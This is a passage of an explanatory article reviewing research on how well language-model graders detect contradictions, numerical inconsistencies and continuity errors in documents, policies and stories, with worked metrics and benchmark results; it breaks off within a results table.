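# How reliably language-model graders judge whether a text is consistent with itself

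## What counts as an inconsistency, and how is a grader tested?

A grader is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to judge a text; research papers often call it an LLM judge. One of its jobs is to check a document for internal consistency, which means deciding whether the statements, numbers and conclusions in it can all hold together. Researchers have tried graders on policy manuals, contracts, radiology reports and scientific papers. Here is a short invented report of the kind a grader might receive:

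> In 2025 the Aldmere library ran a ten-week reading course for adults who had never taken one of its courses. It enrolled 40 people at Northgate, 35 at Millbrook and 30 at Easton, 115 in all. The average score on a reading test rose from 61 in the first week to 68 in the last. Several participants who were taking the course for a second year helped the newcomers. The course raises reading scores more than private tuition does.

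### Three kinds of fault

The first and fourth sentences form a contradiction, meaning two or more passages that cannot all be true, because nobody can be new to the library's courses and also back for a second year. The branch figures add up to 105, so the total of 115 is a numerical inconsistency, a figure that disagrees with another figure in the text or with what a reader can calculate from it. This is also a contradiction, but it has its own name because finding it takes arithmetic. The last sentence is an unsupported claim, a statement for which the text, or the source it relies on, gives insufficient evidence. The claim might be true, but the report has no data on private tuition.

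If we delete the report's fourth sentence, change the total to 105 and end the report after the test scores, it becomes consistent. It would still be entirely false if the library had never run the course, and a grader that sees only the text couldn't tell. When two passages contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't reveal which.

In practice, consistency checks can turn into fact-checks. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. One error it reported was a dataset size given as 30 million pairs, when the real dataset has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training and not from the paper. Catching this error is useful, but it is fact-checking, and a test that counts it as a success measures more than internal consistency.

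"Cannot all be true" can be read strictly or loosely. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) considered the strict logical standard, under which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true. They chose a looser standard, under which the two need only be extremely unlikely to be true together. By this standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other, even though each could have sold the other a boat. The passages must also be about the same thing, so a width of 25 miles for Pluto's moon doesn't contradict a width of 5,100 kilometres for Titan.

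Rules need a slightly different test because they aren't true or false in the way reports are. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for conflicts in workplace policies. They count two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff are therefore compatible, since no employee falls under both. Much of the difficulty is in judging whether two clauses apply to the same situation. When GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected a real conflict in their tests, it had usually judged that the clauses governed different situations.

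### What goes in and what comes out

A grader receives a text and instructions, and sometimes a source to check the text against. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one of the simplest versions in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They gave the model a whole document and asked whether it contradicted itself. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" and quote the sentences that contradicted each other. In the simplest set-up that Sami and colleagues tried, the grader receives two clauses without any surrounding text and returns a verdict, a confidence level (high or low) and a reason. A grader that checks a summary against its article may instead return a score, such as one from 1 to 5.

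The reason is the grader's justification for its verdict. It can be a good argument but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't mention the features of the input that produced the verdict.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a set of documents contains ten real errors, and a grader reports eight errors, six of which are real. Its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real errors that it reports, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

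The harmonic mean matters because it is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. Sami and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-4, 844 candidate pairs of clauses from a university's regulations, without the surrounding text. It confirmed all 50 known contradictions, for a recall of 1.00, but it also produced 506 false alarms, for a precision of 0.09. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55. The F1 of 0.165 is a much fairer measure, because about ten in eleven of the pairs the model flagged were false alarms.

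A grader can score well on these figures and still misidentify the error. For example, it could correctly call the library report inconsistent but quote the sentence about test scores, which has nothing wrong with it. Localisation means pointing to the passages that contain the error. Tan and colleagues count a hit only if the grader's quotations include every sentence on the answer key. A grader could meet that standard by quoting the entire document, so they also measure what share of the quoted sentences are on the key.

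A grader can correctly judge a text inconsistent but give the wrong explanation. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), annotators read the explanations that sixteen models gave for calling faulty summaries inconsistent. Only three of the models gave an entirely correct explanation more than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo gave more accurate verdicts than Claude v1.3 but about half as many correct explanations.

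### Agreement beyond chance

Precision and recall need an answer key. Often there is none, only a person's opinion, and then the natural thing to measure is how often grader and person agree. Say that both of them judge 100 documents:

| | Person: inconsistent | Person: consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: inconsistent | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Grader: consistent | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

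They agree on 80 documents, so raw agreement is 0.80. But two raters who each picked 30 documents at random would agree quite often as well. Both would say "inconsistent" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the documents and both would say "consistent" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

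Correcting for chance agreement matters more as errors get rarer. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Similarly, if a grader calls every document consistent and a careful person finds inconsistencies in 5 out of 100, the two agree 95% of the time but kappa is zero.

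Haldar and Hockenmaier use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales. They take 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. People don't always agree with each other that well, so it makes sense to compare a grader's kappa with the human figure for the same task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this comparison for graders that score the accuracy of answers. The human average was 0.801, and the models that passed as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

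### Three meanings of "reliable"

Calling a grader reliable can mean that it is right, that it agrees with people, or that it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same text. Studies tend to measure one of these properties, and readers then assume the grader has the other two.

Checking whether a grader repeats its verdict is the weakest of the three tests, because a grader can give the same wrong verdict every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 short answers for quality, three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the answers. Its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, while the nine human raters correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Both models are weak by current standards, and they scored general quality rather than consistency, so these figures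 shouldn't be applied to modern graders.

A grader may also disagree with itself when it repeats a test. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with the same prompt, to judge whether summaries were consistent with their articles. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. They report that turning off random sampling, so that a model always gives the same output, lowers accuracy, but the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Their evidence for majority voting is more convincing, since a vote over the three runs beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

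The difference between being right and agreeing with people is easier to overlook, because human labels usually serve as the answer key. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries that GPT-4 had called inconsistent and that an existing benchmark labelled consistent. In 80 of these cases the model's explanation identified a real inconsistency that the human annotators had missed. Anyone scoring GPT-4 against that benchmark would have counted all 80 as its mistakes. (They checked only this one kind of disagreement, so the exercise can't tell us how often the people were right and the model wrong.)

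### Planted errors and natural errors

To measure recall, a tester has to know every error in a document, and real documents don't come with a list of their errors. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) created errors for this reason, since hospitals don't routinely annotate mistakes in their reports. It changed only the conclusion of a real scan report and kept the findings intact, so that any mismatch had a known cause. Errors inserted on purpose, so that testers know where they are, are called planted errors.

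In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts. The examples match the faults in the library report fairly well. In one, a "2.25× speed-up" in the introduction became "2.5×" while the results section kept the old figure. In another, a statement that training and test data did not overlap was changed to say that they did. In a third, a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones was said to "consistently surpass" them all, with no new results to support the claim. Alharbi also checked that a reader could detect each error from what remained in the manuscript, because otherwise a miss might be the fault of the test rather than the grader.

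Even a well-made test of this kind measures recall only on the errors the tester chose to plant, and testers choose very differently. *FLAWS* (2025), a test on scientific papers, had two models write the errors, then used a series of filters to remove the invalid and easy ones. The filters kept 39% of the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and 7% of those GPT-5 wrote. A grader's recall would presumably have been much higher without the filters.

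A grader's measured recall also depends on the mix of errors in the test set. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and other real sources and compared them with a standard test set that people had constructed for research. Mismatched numbers made up 29.0% of the real contradictions and 8.8% of the constructed ones. A grader that catches 90% of numerical contradictions and 30% of all others would have a recall of about 47% on the first collection and 35% on the second.

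Natural errors, which writers made by accident, avoid this problem. People can measure a grader's precision on them by checking each error it reports, but they can't measure its recall because they can't count the errors it missed. Bianchi and colleagues therefore ran two separate tests of their checker. For precision, they reviewed 316 errors it had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. For recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them. Both figures are sensible, though the researchers did the confirming themselves. Combining them into an F1 score would be a mistake because they describe different errors in different papers.

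Other readers can supply part of an answer key for natural errors. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers reported in 353 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The errors are real and their locations are known, but recall on them does not measure whether a grader finds the kinds of errors reviewers tend to miss.

Some direct evidence suggests that planted errors make graders look better than they are, though it comes from database queries rather than documents. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system meant to withhold wrong answers to questions about a database. The system withheld 70–90% of the faulty answers when the planted error was of a kind left to a language-model grader to catch, and 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. Part of the 70–90% isn't detection,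 since the system also withheld a third or more of the same answers before errors were planted in them. The gap is still large enough to treat recall on planted errors as a probable upper estimate of recall on natural ones.

Measured precision can also be too low. When testers plant errors in real documents, those documents may already contain others, and if a grader finds one of these, testers count the finding as a false alarm. Sami and colleagues rechecked the supposed false alarms from the university's regulations and found three genuine contradictions among them. In one, two policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. Such checks are rare. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations in which 87% of the conflicts were synthetic.

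### From sentence pairs to whole documents

The earliest systems were entailment models, which are given a pair of passages and decide whether one implies the other, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The system that de Marneffe and colleagues built in 2008 caught about 32% of the contradictions in one set of pairs, at a precision of about 62%. Later researchers used entailment models to compare summaries with their sources. Language models then took over this task, and SummEdits, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in 2023, tested both kinds of grader. The researchers started from summaries that an annotator had verified, had a model make many small edits to each, and had the annotator mark which edits made the summary inconsistent with its source. This gave 6,348 summaries in ten domains, from news to Shakespeare. Graders were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of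 their success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, where guessing scores 50%. An entailment-based method scored 58.8% and most language models did little better, but GPT-4 reached 82.4%, against an estimated 90.9% for humans. In all these tests the grader was told which two texts to compare. A contradiction inside a long document could lie between any two of its sentences, and the 1,755 clauses in one of the policy collections that Sami and colleagues used form more than 1.5 million pairs. Late in 2023, *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models* (Li, Raheja and Kumar) introduced ContraDoc, the first human-annotated dataset of self-contradictions in long documents, in which the grader gets the whole text and has to find the contradiction itself.

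## How do graders find contradictions within a document?

A grader has to find the conflicting passages in a document and then recognise that they conflict. Finding them is usually harder. When Li, Raheja and Kumar gave GPT-4 a document and one half of a known contradiction, it found the other half 77.2% of the time. When they gave it only the document and asked it to decide whether the document contradicted itself and to quote the evidence, it succeeded on 35.6% of the inconsistent documents. The three main ways to search are to compare every pair of sentences, to give a language model the whole document at once, and to have the model search several times.

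### Comparing every pair of sentences

The oldest method uses entailment models. A program pairs every sentence in the document with every other, has the model label each pair, and reports the pairs labelled as contradictions. Hsu and colleagues used a pairwise model like this in 2021 on Wikipedia articles that editors had tagged as self-contradictory.

Checking every pair of sentences leads to false alarms because there are so many pairs. A document of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so one with 38 sentences, about the average for the inconsistent documents in ContraDoc, has 703. Even a very good entailment model, with a false alarm on only 1% of pairs that don't contradict each other, would report about seven contradictions in a document of that length that has none. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that such a document gets through without a false alarm is 0.99 to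 the power of 703, which is less than one in a thousand. For nine in ten of these documents to get through, the model would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one pair in 6,700.

When a grader compares every pair of sentences, most of its reports can be false even if the document does contain a contradiction. If it reports one real contradiction and seven false ones, its precision is about one in eight, even if it missed no real contradictions. Longer documents produce more false reports, since doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A document of 76 sentences has 2,850 pairs, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 28 or 29 false reports.

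Comparing sentences in pairs also misses some contradictions. Any two of the statements "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Ann" can be true together, but not all three. The method also never tests for contradictions within a single sentence, and ContraDoc contains 73 of these. And a sentence that begins "She left the next day" means little without the sentences before it. Some checkers for stories reduce these problems by extracting the facts first and comparing only those that belong together.

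### Giving a language model the whole document

A language model can read the whole document at once, with each sentence in context, so nobody has to choose in advance which sentences to compare. ContraDoc was an early test of how well this works.

To build it, Li and colleagues took news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of 100 to 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They had GPT-4 pick out statements in each document and write a contradictory version of each. In one example, a woman who donated her kidney to a stranger instead donates it to a close friend. GPT-4 tended to change only a few words, so it also wrote a reworded version. A program then either added the new sentence and kept the original, or replaced the original.

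Clumsy edits would have revealed which documents had been altered, so the program filtered them out. It rejected an edit if it made the document noticeably less predictable to a language model, or if the new sentence didn't fit naturally with the sentences before and after it, according to a second model, BERT. Two annotators then checked whether each remaining document contradicted itself, with the relevant sentences highlighted. This left 449 inconsistent documents, 271 made by replacement and 178 by insertion. The 442 consistent documents include unedited ones from the same sources and edited ones in which neither annotator saw a contradiction.

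Li and colleagues gave four models three tasks. In the first, the model only had to say whether the document contradicted itself. In the second, they told the model that the document contained one contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to reveal it. In the third, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" and quote its evidence if it answered "yes". A quotation counted as correct if it included the planted sentence.

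| Model | Task 1: inconsistent documents flagged | Task 2: planted sentence among five | Task 3: inconsistent documents flagged | Task 3: evidence correct when flagged | Task 3: flagged with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 70.2% | 39% | 92.7% | 35.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 13.4% | 48.2% | 83% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2% | 42.8% | 41% | 41.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 | 38.3% | 20.4% | 95% | 14.5% | 13.8% |

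(The paper seems to print GPT-3.5's results for the third task under the wrong headings. The 41% for documents flagged follows from its counts of right and wrong verdicts.)

On the first task, all four models had an accuracy between 50.1% and 53.8%, hardly better than tossing a coin. GPT-3.5 output "yes" for one document out of 891. On the second task, picking five sentences at random would have found the planted one 16% of the time, so Llama 2 did only slightly better than chance.

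GPT-4's results depended heavily on the question. It flagged 8% of the inconsistent documents when asked only whether they were consistent, and 39% when it also had to quote evidence. When it was told that a document contained a contradiction, it located the contradiction 70% of the time. That last task is more lenient, because it allows five sentences as an answer instead of the two allowed when quoting evidence, but GPT-4 could evidently spot many contradictions that it didn't report.

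People did no better. Li and colleagues gave 150 of the documents to human readers, one per document. The readers flagged 36% of the inconsistent documents. They flagged the document and correctly located the contradiction in 26.7% of cases, compared with 34.7% for GPT-4 on the same documents. The annotators who verified the dataset had an easier job because they already knew where to look.

### Which contradictions are hardest?

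Annotators sorted the contradictions into eight overlapping types. When GPT-4 was told that a document contained a contradiction, it located 87.7% of those involving numbers and 85.1% of those in which one sentence negates another. The rate fell to 72.0% for mutually exclusive relationships, 61.4% for conflicting opinions or perspectives, 55.6% for effects that don't match their causes and 50.0% for emotions. The figures for relationships and causes are rough because they come from only 25 and 36 documents, respectively.

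The low-scoring types are also the ones where it is most debatable whether the statements "cannot all be true". In one emotion example, a rescue team searches "worriedly" for a boy in one version and "happily" in the other. That is odd, but a strict reader could say that the team's mood changed. A grader that doesn't flag this may be applying a stricter standard for contradiction than the annotators did.

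GPT-4 located contradictions more often when their halves were further apart, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected. It located 89.0% of those with halves more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of those with halves closer together but in different sentences, and 50.7% of those within one sentence. Document length made no consistent difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the type of contradiction explains this, because the types are spread unevenly over the documents. Emotional contradictions, for instance, appear in 40% of the stories and 5.3% of the Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 did worst on stories and best on Wikipedia.

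These models are now several generations old. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on all 891 documents. It missed 31% of the inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.7%. This is much better than GPT-4's near-random verdicts, but the ranking of contradiction types by difficulty has barely changed. GPT-6 Sol flagged 90% of the documents with contradictions in negation or numbers, 71% of those with contradictions in content or facts, and 40% of those with contradictions in perspective or emotion.

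How a contradiction was made mattered just as much. GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of the contradictions made by inserting a sentence and 53% of those made by replacing a statement. An inserted sentence contradicts a statement that is still in the document, while a replacement removes that statement, so the grader has to notice a conflict with what the rest of the text implies. Some of the replacements may also be weak contradictions that the annotators accepted because highlighting drew their attention to them. If so, part of the 31% reflects the dataset rather than the model.

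Liu and colleagues also tested five "decision models", which return a label and its probability instead of writing text. The best of them, from Perplexity, reached a balanced accuracy of 75.0% on ContraDoc. It was more cautious than GPT-6 Sol, missing 45% of the inconsistent documents but wrongly flagging only 5% of the consistent ones. It was also much worse on replacements, catching only 32%. On a larger set that combined ContraDoc with step-by-step reasoning problems, it cost 0.6% as much to run as GPT-6 Sol. That seems like a good trade for someone who has a very large number of documents to screen and can tolerate the misses.

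### When a correct "yes" rests on the wrong sentences

A yes-or-no score can make a grader look better at finding contradictions than it is. In the third ContraDoc task, Llama 2 flagged 95% of the inconsistent documents, but it also flagged about 98% of the consistent ones. When it correctly flagged a document, its quotations included the planted sentence only 14.5% of the time.

A better grader can also be right for the wrong reason, and an editor who follows up its quotation will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the document is fine. Tan and colleagues therefore score the quoted sentences with three measures:

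- An **evidence hit** is 1 if the grader quotes every sentence on the answer key and 0 otherwise.
- **Evidence precision** is the share of the quoted sentences that are on the key.
- **Evidence recall** is the share of the sentences on the key that the grader quotes.

If the key lists sentences 4 and 19, and the grader quotes 4, 7, 11 and 19, it scores a hit, with precision of 2/4 and recall of 2/2. If it quotes only 4 and 7, it doesn't score a hit, and precision and recall are both 1/2.

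The evidence hit rate is the average over all the inconsistent documents, including those the grader failed to flag. Tan and colleagues also report the average over correctly flagged documents only, the hit rate when correct. A short derivation connects the two. Let P be the number of inconsistent documents, F the number of those that the grader flags, and H the number on which it scores a hit. A grader that says "no" quotes nothing, so every hit must come from a flagged document, and

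evidence hit rate = H/P = (F/P) × (H/F) = recall of documents × hit rate when correct

For example, suppose a grader flags 150 out of 200 inconsistent documents and quotes the right sentences in 90 of them. Its recall is 150/200 = 0.75 and its hit rate when correct is 90/150 = 0.60, so its evidence hit rate is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Reporting only recall would credit the grader with 60 documents in which it hadn't fully identified the problem. Average evidence precision and recall split into two factors in the same way, because an unflagged document contributes zero to both.

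Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on ContraDoc with one request per document. It flagged 76.3% of the 449 inconsistent documents (its recall) and quoted the planted sentence in 70.3% of those, which gives an evidence hit rate of 53.6%. It therefore flagged about 100 inconsistent documents without quoting the planted sentence. Because it also flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents, many of those 100 verdicts were probably false alarms that counted as correct only because the document had a contradiction somewhere else. A few may have been based on real contradictions in the original text that the answer key doesn't include.

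ContraDoc's answer key lists only the planted sentence as evidence, but graders are prompted for sentences that contradict each other. A grader that correctly quotes both halves of the contradiction therefore gets an evidence precision of 0.5, so GPT-4o's average of 0.349 on the documents it correctly flagged is less bad than it looks.

### Longer documents

ContraDoc's documents are short, and the lack of a length effect doesn't hold for the longer reports that a professional might want checked. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had financial experts plant one error in each of 500 documents, mostly financial and economic reports. The median length was about 35,000 tokens, about sixteen times the length of ContraDoc's longest document. The model had to list every inconsistency it could find, with quotations and an explanation. The best model,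 GPT-5, found 64% of the planted errors in the test documents, and performance fell as documents got longer.

GPT-5 also reported errors that nobody had planted. Lovering and colleagues checked 196 of these reports, from 50 computational linguistics papers, and judged 136 (69%) to be real errors. That is precise enough to be useful, because an author can check a reported inconsistency much faster than they could find one.

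*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) includes a small comparison that suggests why long documents are difficult. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 found one of them when given the full papers and 12 when given only the relevant sections. It also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human had missed. The study attributes GPT-5's poor result on the full papers to the limited amount of text a model can take in, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Lovering and colleagues gave models documents of up to 105,000 tokens. More likely, GPT-5 had all the text but didn't compare the right passages. Thirteen cases are very few, though a jump from one to 12 is hard to attribute to chance. Cutting out the relevant section also requires knowing where the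 contradiction is.

### Searching again

If a grader tends to miss things on a single reading, an obvious remedy is to make it read again. Tan and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, the majority decides the verdict, and if that is "yes" the quotations are pooled. In self-criticism, the model reviews its first answer and revises it unless it is confident. Their own method, redact-and-retry, works as follows:

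1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, which sentences are the evidence.
2. If it says "yes", delete the quoted sentences from the document.
3. Ask the same question about what is left, and repeat until the model says "no".
4. Pool all the quoted sentences. The verdict from the first round stands.

Deleting what the model has already reported between rounds stops it from reporting it again and leaves less text to search. Each round can only add quotations, so the hit rate can't fall below its first-round level. Precision can fall, though, because the added quotations may be wrong. On ContraDoc, GPT-4o ended up quoting an average of 6.4 sentences per document instead of about two.

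Tan and colleagues added a filter to trim the list. The model receives the pooled sentences without the document and picks out those it judges truly inconsistent. In the constrained version, which they preferred, it must keep at least one sentence. The unconstrained version lets it reject them all, in which case the verdict changes to "no".

ContraDoc has only one planted sentence per document, so it can't test whether a grader finds a second contradiction. ContraDocPaired tests this by joining inconsistent documents in pairs, the longest with the shortest and so on, which gives 224 documents with two planted sentences each. The table shows evidence hit rates on both sets. On ContraDocPaired, a grader must find both planted sentences to score a hit.

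| Method | ContraDoc, GPT-4o | ContraDoc, LLaMA3.2-90B | ContraDocPaired, GPT-4o | ContraDocPaired, LLaMA3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.536 | 0.412 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Self-consistency | 0.556 | 0.438 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Self-criticism | 0.490 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 0.634 | 0.475 | 0.351 | 0.129 |
| Redact-and-retry, constrained filter | 0.571 | 0.408 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

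With a single request, GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of the paired documents but never quoted both planted sentences (the zero in the third column). It quoted about two sentences per document, which is enough for only one contradiction, so a document may still contain another after the reported one is fixed.

Redact-and-retry clearly helps with this, but the filter removes most of the gain. GPT-4o's hit rate on the paired documents rose from 0 to 0.351 with the retries, then fell to 0.054 with the filter, which left 2.5 sentences on average. Tan and colleagues recommend the filtered version as the best all-round method because it also has the highest evidence precision (0.289 for GPT-4o on ContraDoc, against 0.267 for a single request and 0.203 for the unfiltered version). Whether it is the best choice depends on what the user wants. For the paired documents, the unfiltered list averages about eight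 of the document's 76 sentences, and a person can read eight sentences quickly. For LLaMA3.2-90B on ContraDoc, the filtered version's hit rate is slightly below that of a single request, so there is little support for using it with weaker models.

No method was clearly best at the yes-or-no verdict. Redact-and-retry with the constrained filter keeps the first answer, so its accuracy on ContraDoc was the same as with a single request (0.680 for GPT-4o and 0.681 for LLaMA3.2-90B). Self-criticism raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 0.765 but lowered LLaMA's to 0.577, because LLaMA withdrew many of its correct answers and its recall fell from 0.616 to 0.267. Self-consistency also raised GPT-4o's accuracy (to 0.744) and lowered LLaMA's (to 0.637).

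Self-criticism raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on ContraDoc to about 76%, close to GPT-6 Sol's 77.7%. This doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because the two tests used different prompts and Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict and probabilities with no explanation. But GPT-4o's gain suggests that GPT-6 Sol would also score higher with a better procedure.

Asking a different model is less promising. Liu and colleagues passed the cases their best decision model was least sure of to a second and a third model. This improved the detection of factual errors, but every version they tried did worse on contradictions than the best model alone. The models' mistakes overlapped more on contradictions than on any other kind of error, so the second model often repeated the first one's mistake.

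### Choosing what to compare

Another approach is to group related passages before comparing them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied it to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They extracted 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 pairs. In nearly all of these pairs, the two rules cover unrelated behaviour.

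In a baseline test, Claude Opus 5 received the whole document in a single prompt. Over five attempts it reported 16 inconsistencies, and two human reviewers rejected all of them. Often it had flagged two passages that seemed to conflict but missed a nearby exception that reconciled them. A coding agent with access to the full document reported nine inconsistencies, none of them valid.

Their own system, VeriSpec, sorts the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26, so that rules from distant sections can be in the same group. Each group contains only rules of equal authority, because the document already gives higher-level rules priority. Claude Opus 5 then examines each group, together with the examples and exceptions needed to interpret the rules. Before reporting a contradiction, it must describe a concrete situation in which two rules both apply, explain why no response could satisfy both,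 and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict.

One inconsistency it found involves a user who asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code. Under one rule, the model shouldn't change anything it wasn't asked to change. Under another, code meant to be run should normally have no syntax errors. If the user's code contains a syntax error, the model can't follow both rules.

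After five passes over every group, VeriSpec had 13 candidates, of which the reviewers confirmed five. Both the grouping and the burden of proof seem to matter. With the same groups but no burden of proof, the model reported 221 inconsistencies, of which three were valid. With the burden of proof but groups that followed the document's own sections, it reported eight, of which one was valid. The code example was among the inconsistencies it missed, because the two rules are in different sections.

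The numbers are small, and a precision of 38.5% still means most reports are wrong. VeriSpec cost $55.62 to run, compared with $4.92 for the whole-document prompt, although the cheaper method found nothing. Xie and colleagues say the number of new candidates had levelled off by the fifth pass, but that was the last pass. Recall can't be calculated because the Model Spec has no answer key.

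## How well do graders follow long stories and large collections of articles?

A story can contain conflicting statements without containing an error. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI fiction writers, gives an example. Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo still believes the key is in the drawer. A sentence reporting his belief conflicts with the facts, but the story is consistent. It becomes inconsistent if Leo comes back and walks straight to the book.

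To notice that error, a grader has to work out what Leo could know, which the story may never state. The grader also has to allow for characters who lie, and to apply the rules of the story's world instead of the real one, since horses in fairy tales can talk. In a novel, a sentence can break a rule set tens of thousands of words earlier.

### Defining a continuity error

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test called FlawedFictions around continuity errors, which are contradictions of facts that a story has established. Let F be the set of all propositions that are true in the world of a story f. A proposition φₑ in F is a continuity error if

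isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

Here F \ {φₑ} means everything in F except φₑ, and ¬φₑ is the negation of φₑ. A statement is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false.

In an invented tale, a ferryman who has been blind since birth recognises a princess in the last act by the colour of her cloak. The rest of the story implies that he couldn't have done this, but only if we add that blind people can't see colours, which isn't stated in the tale. Ahuja and colleagues therefore give a broader version of the definition, which includes the reader's background beliefs as long as they also hold in the story's world. If a witch restores the ferryman's sight in the second act, the story no longer implies that he couldn't recognise the cloak, so there is no error.

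The definition compares a statement with everything else at once, so it also covers contradictions among three or more statements. It doesn't identify which statement is the mistake. If we set aside the ferryman's blindness instead, the recognition scene implies that he could see, so both statements count as errors. Characters' lies are not a problem in principle, because F contains what is true in the story, not whatever the characters say. But a grader has to infer what belongs in F from the text alone.

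### How FlawedFictions plants an error

The method rewrites a human-written story as if one early fact were false, then puts the original beginning back:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and setting, and rates how much each one matters later. Only moderately important facts go forward, because negating a trivial one may change nothing and negating a central one may turn the story into nonsense.
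3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story with one of these facts negated.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A filter removes stories with no change in one of the later acts, or with more than five changes in total. GPT-4o then looks at the changed lines and has to call them an error in at least four out of five attempts.
6. At least three people check each remaining story, and the majority decides.

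In the rewritten tale, the ferryman can see from the start. The joined version opens with him blind and continues with him sighted.

People accepted about 70% of the edited stories. The 207 accepted stories and 207 unedited ones make up a test set of 414, with an average length of 731 words. Ahuja and colleagues also made a set of 200 longer stories, each 1,200 to 4,000 words long, and 97 of these stories have a planted error.

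Graders receive an accuracy score and a stricter localisation score. For localisation, a grader gets a point for a consistent story if it reports no error. For a flawed story, it gets a point only if it flags the story and correctly identifies at least one sentence containing the error and one that the error contradicts. About half the stories are consistent, so a grader that always answers "no error" scores about 0.50 on both measures.

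| Grader | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: localisation | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
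| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |

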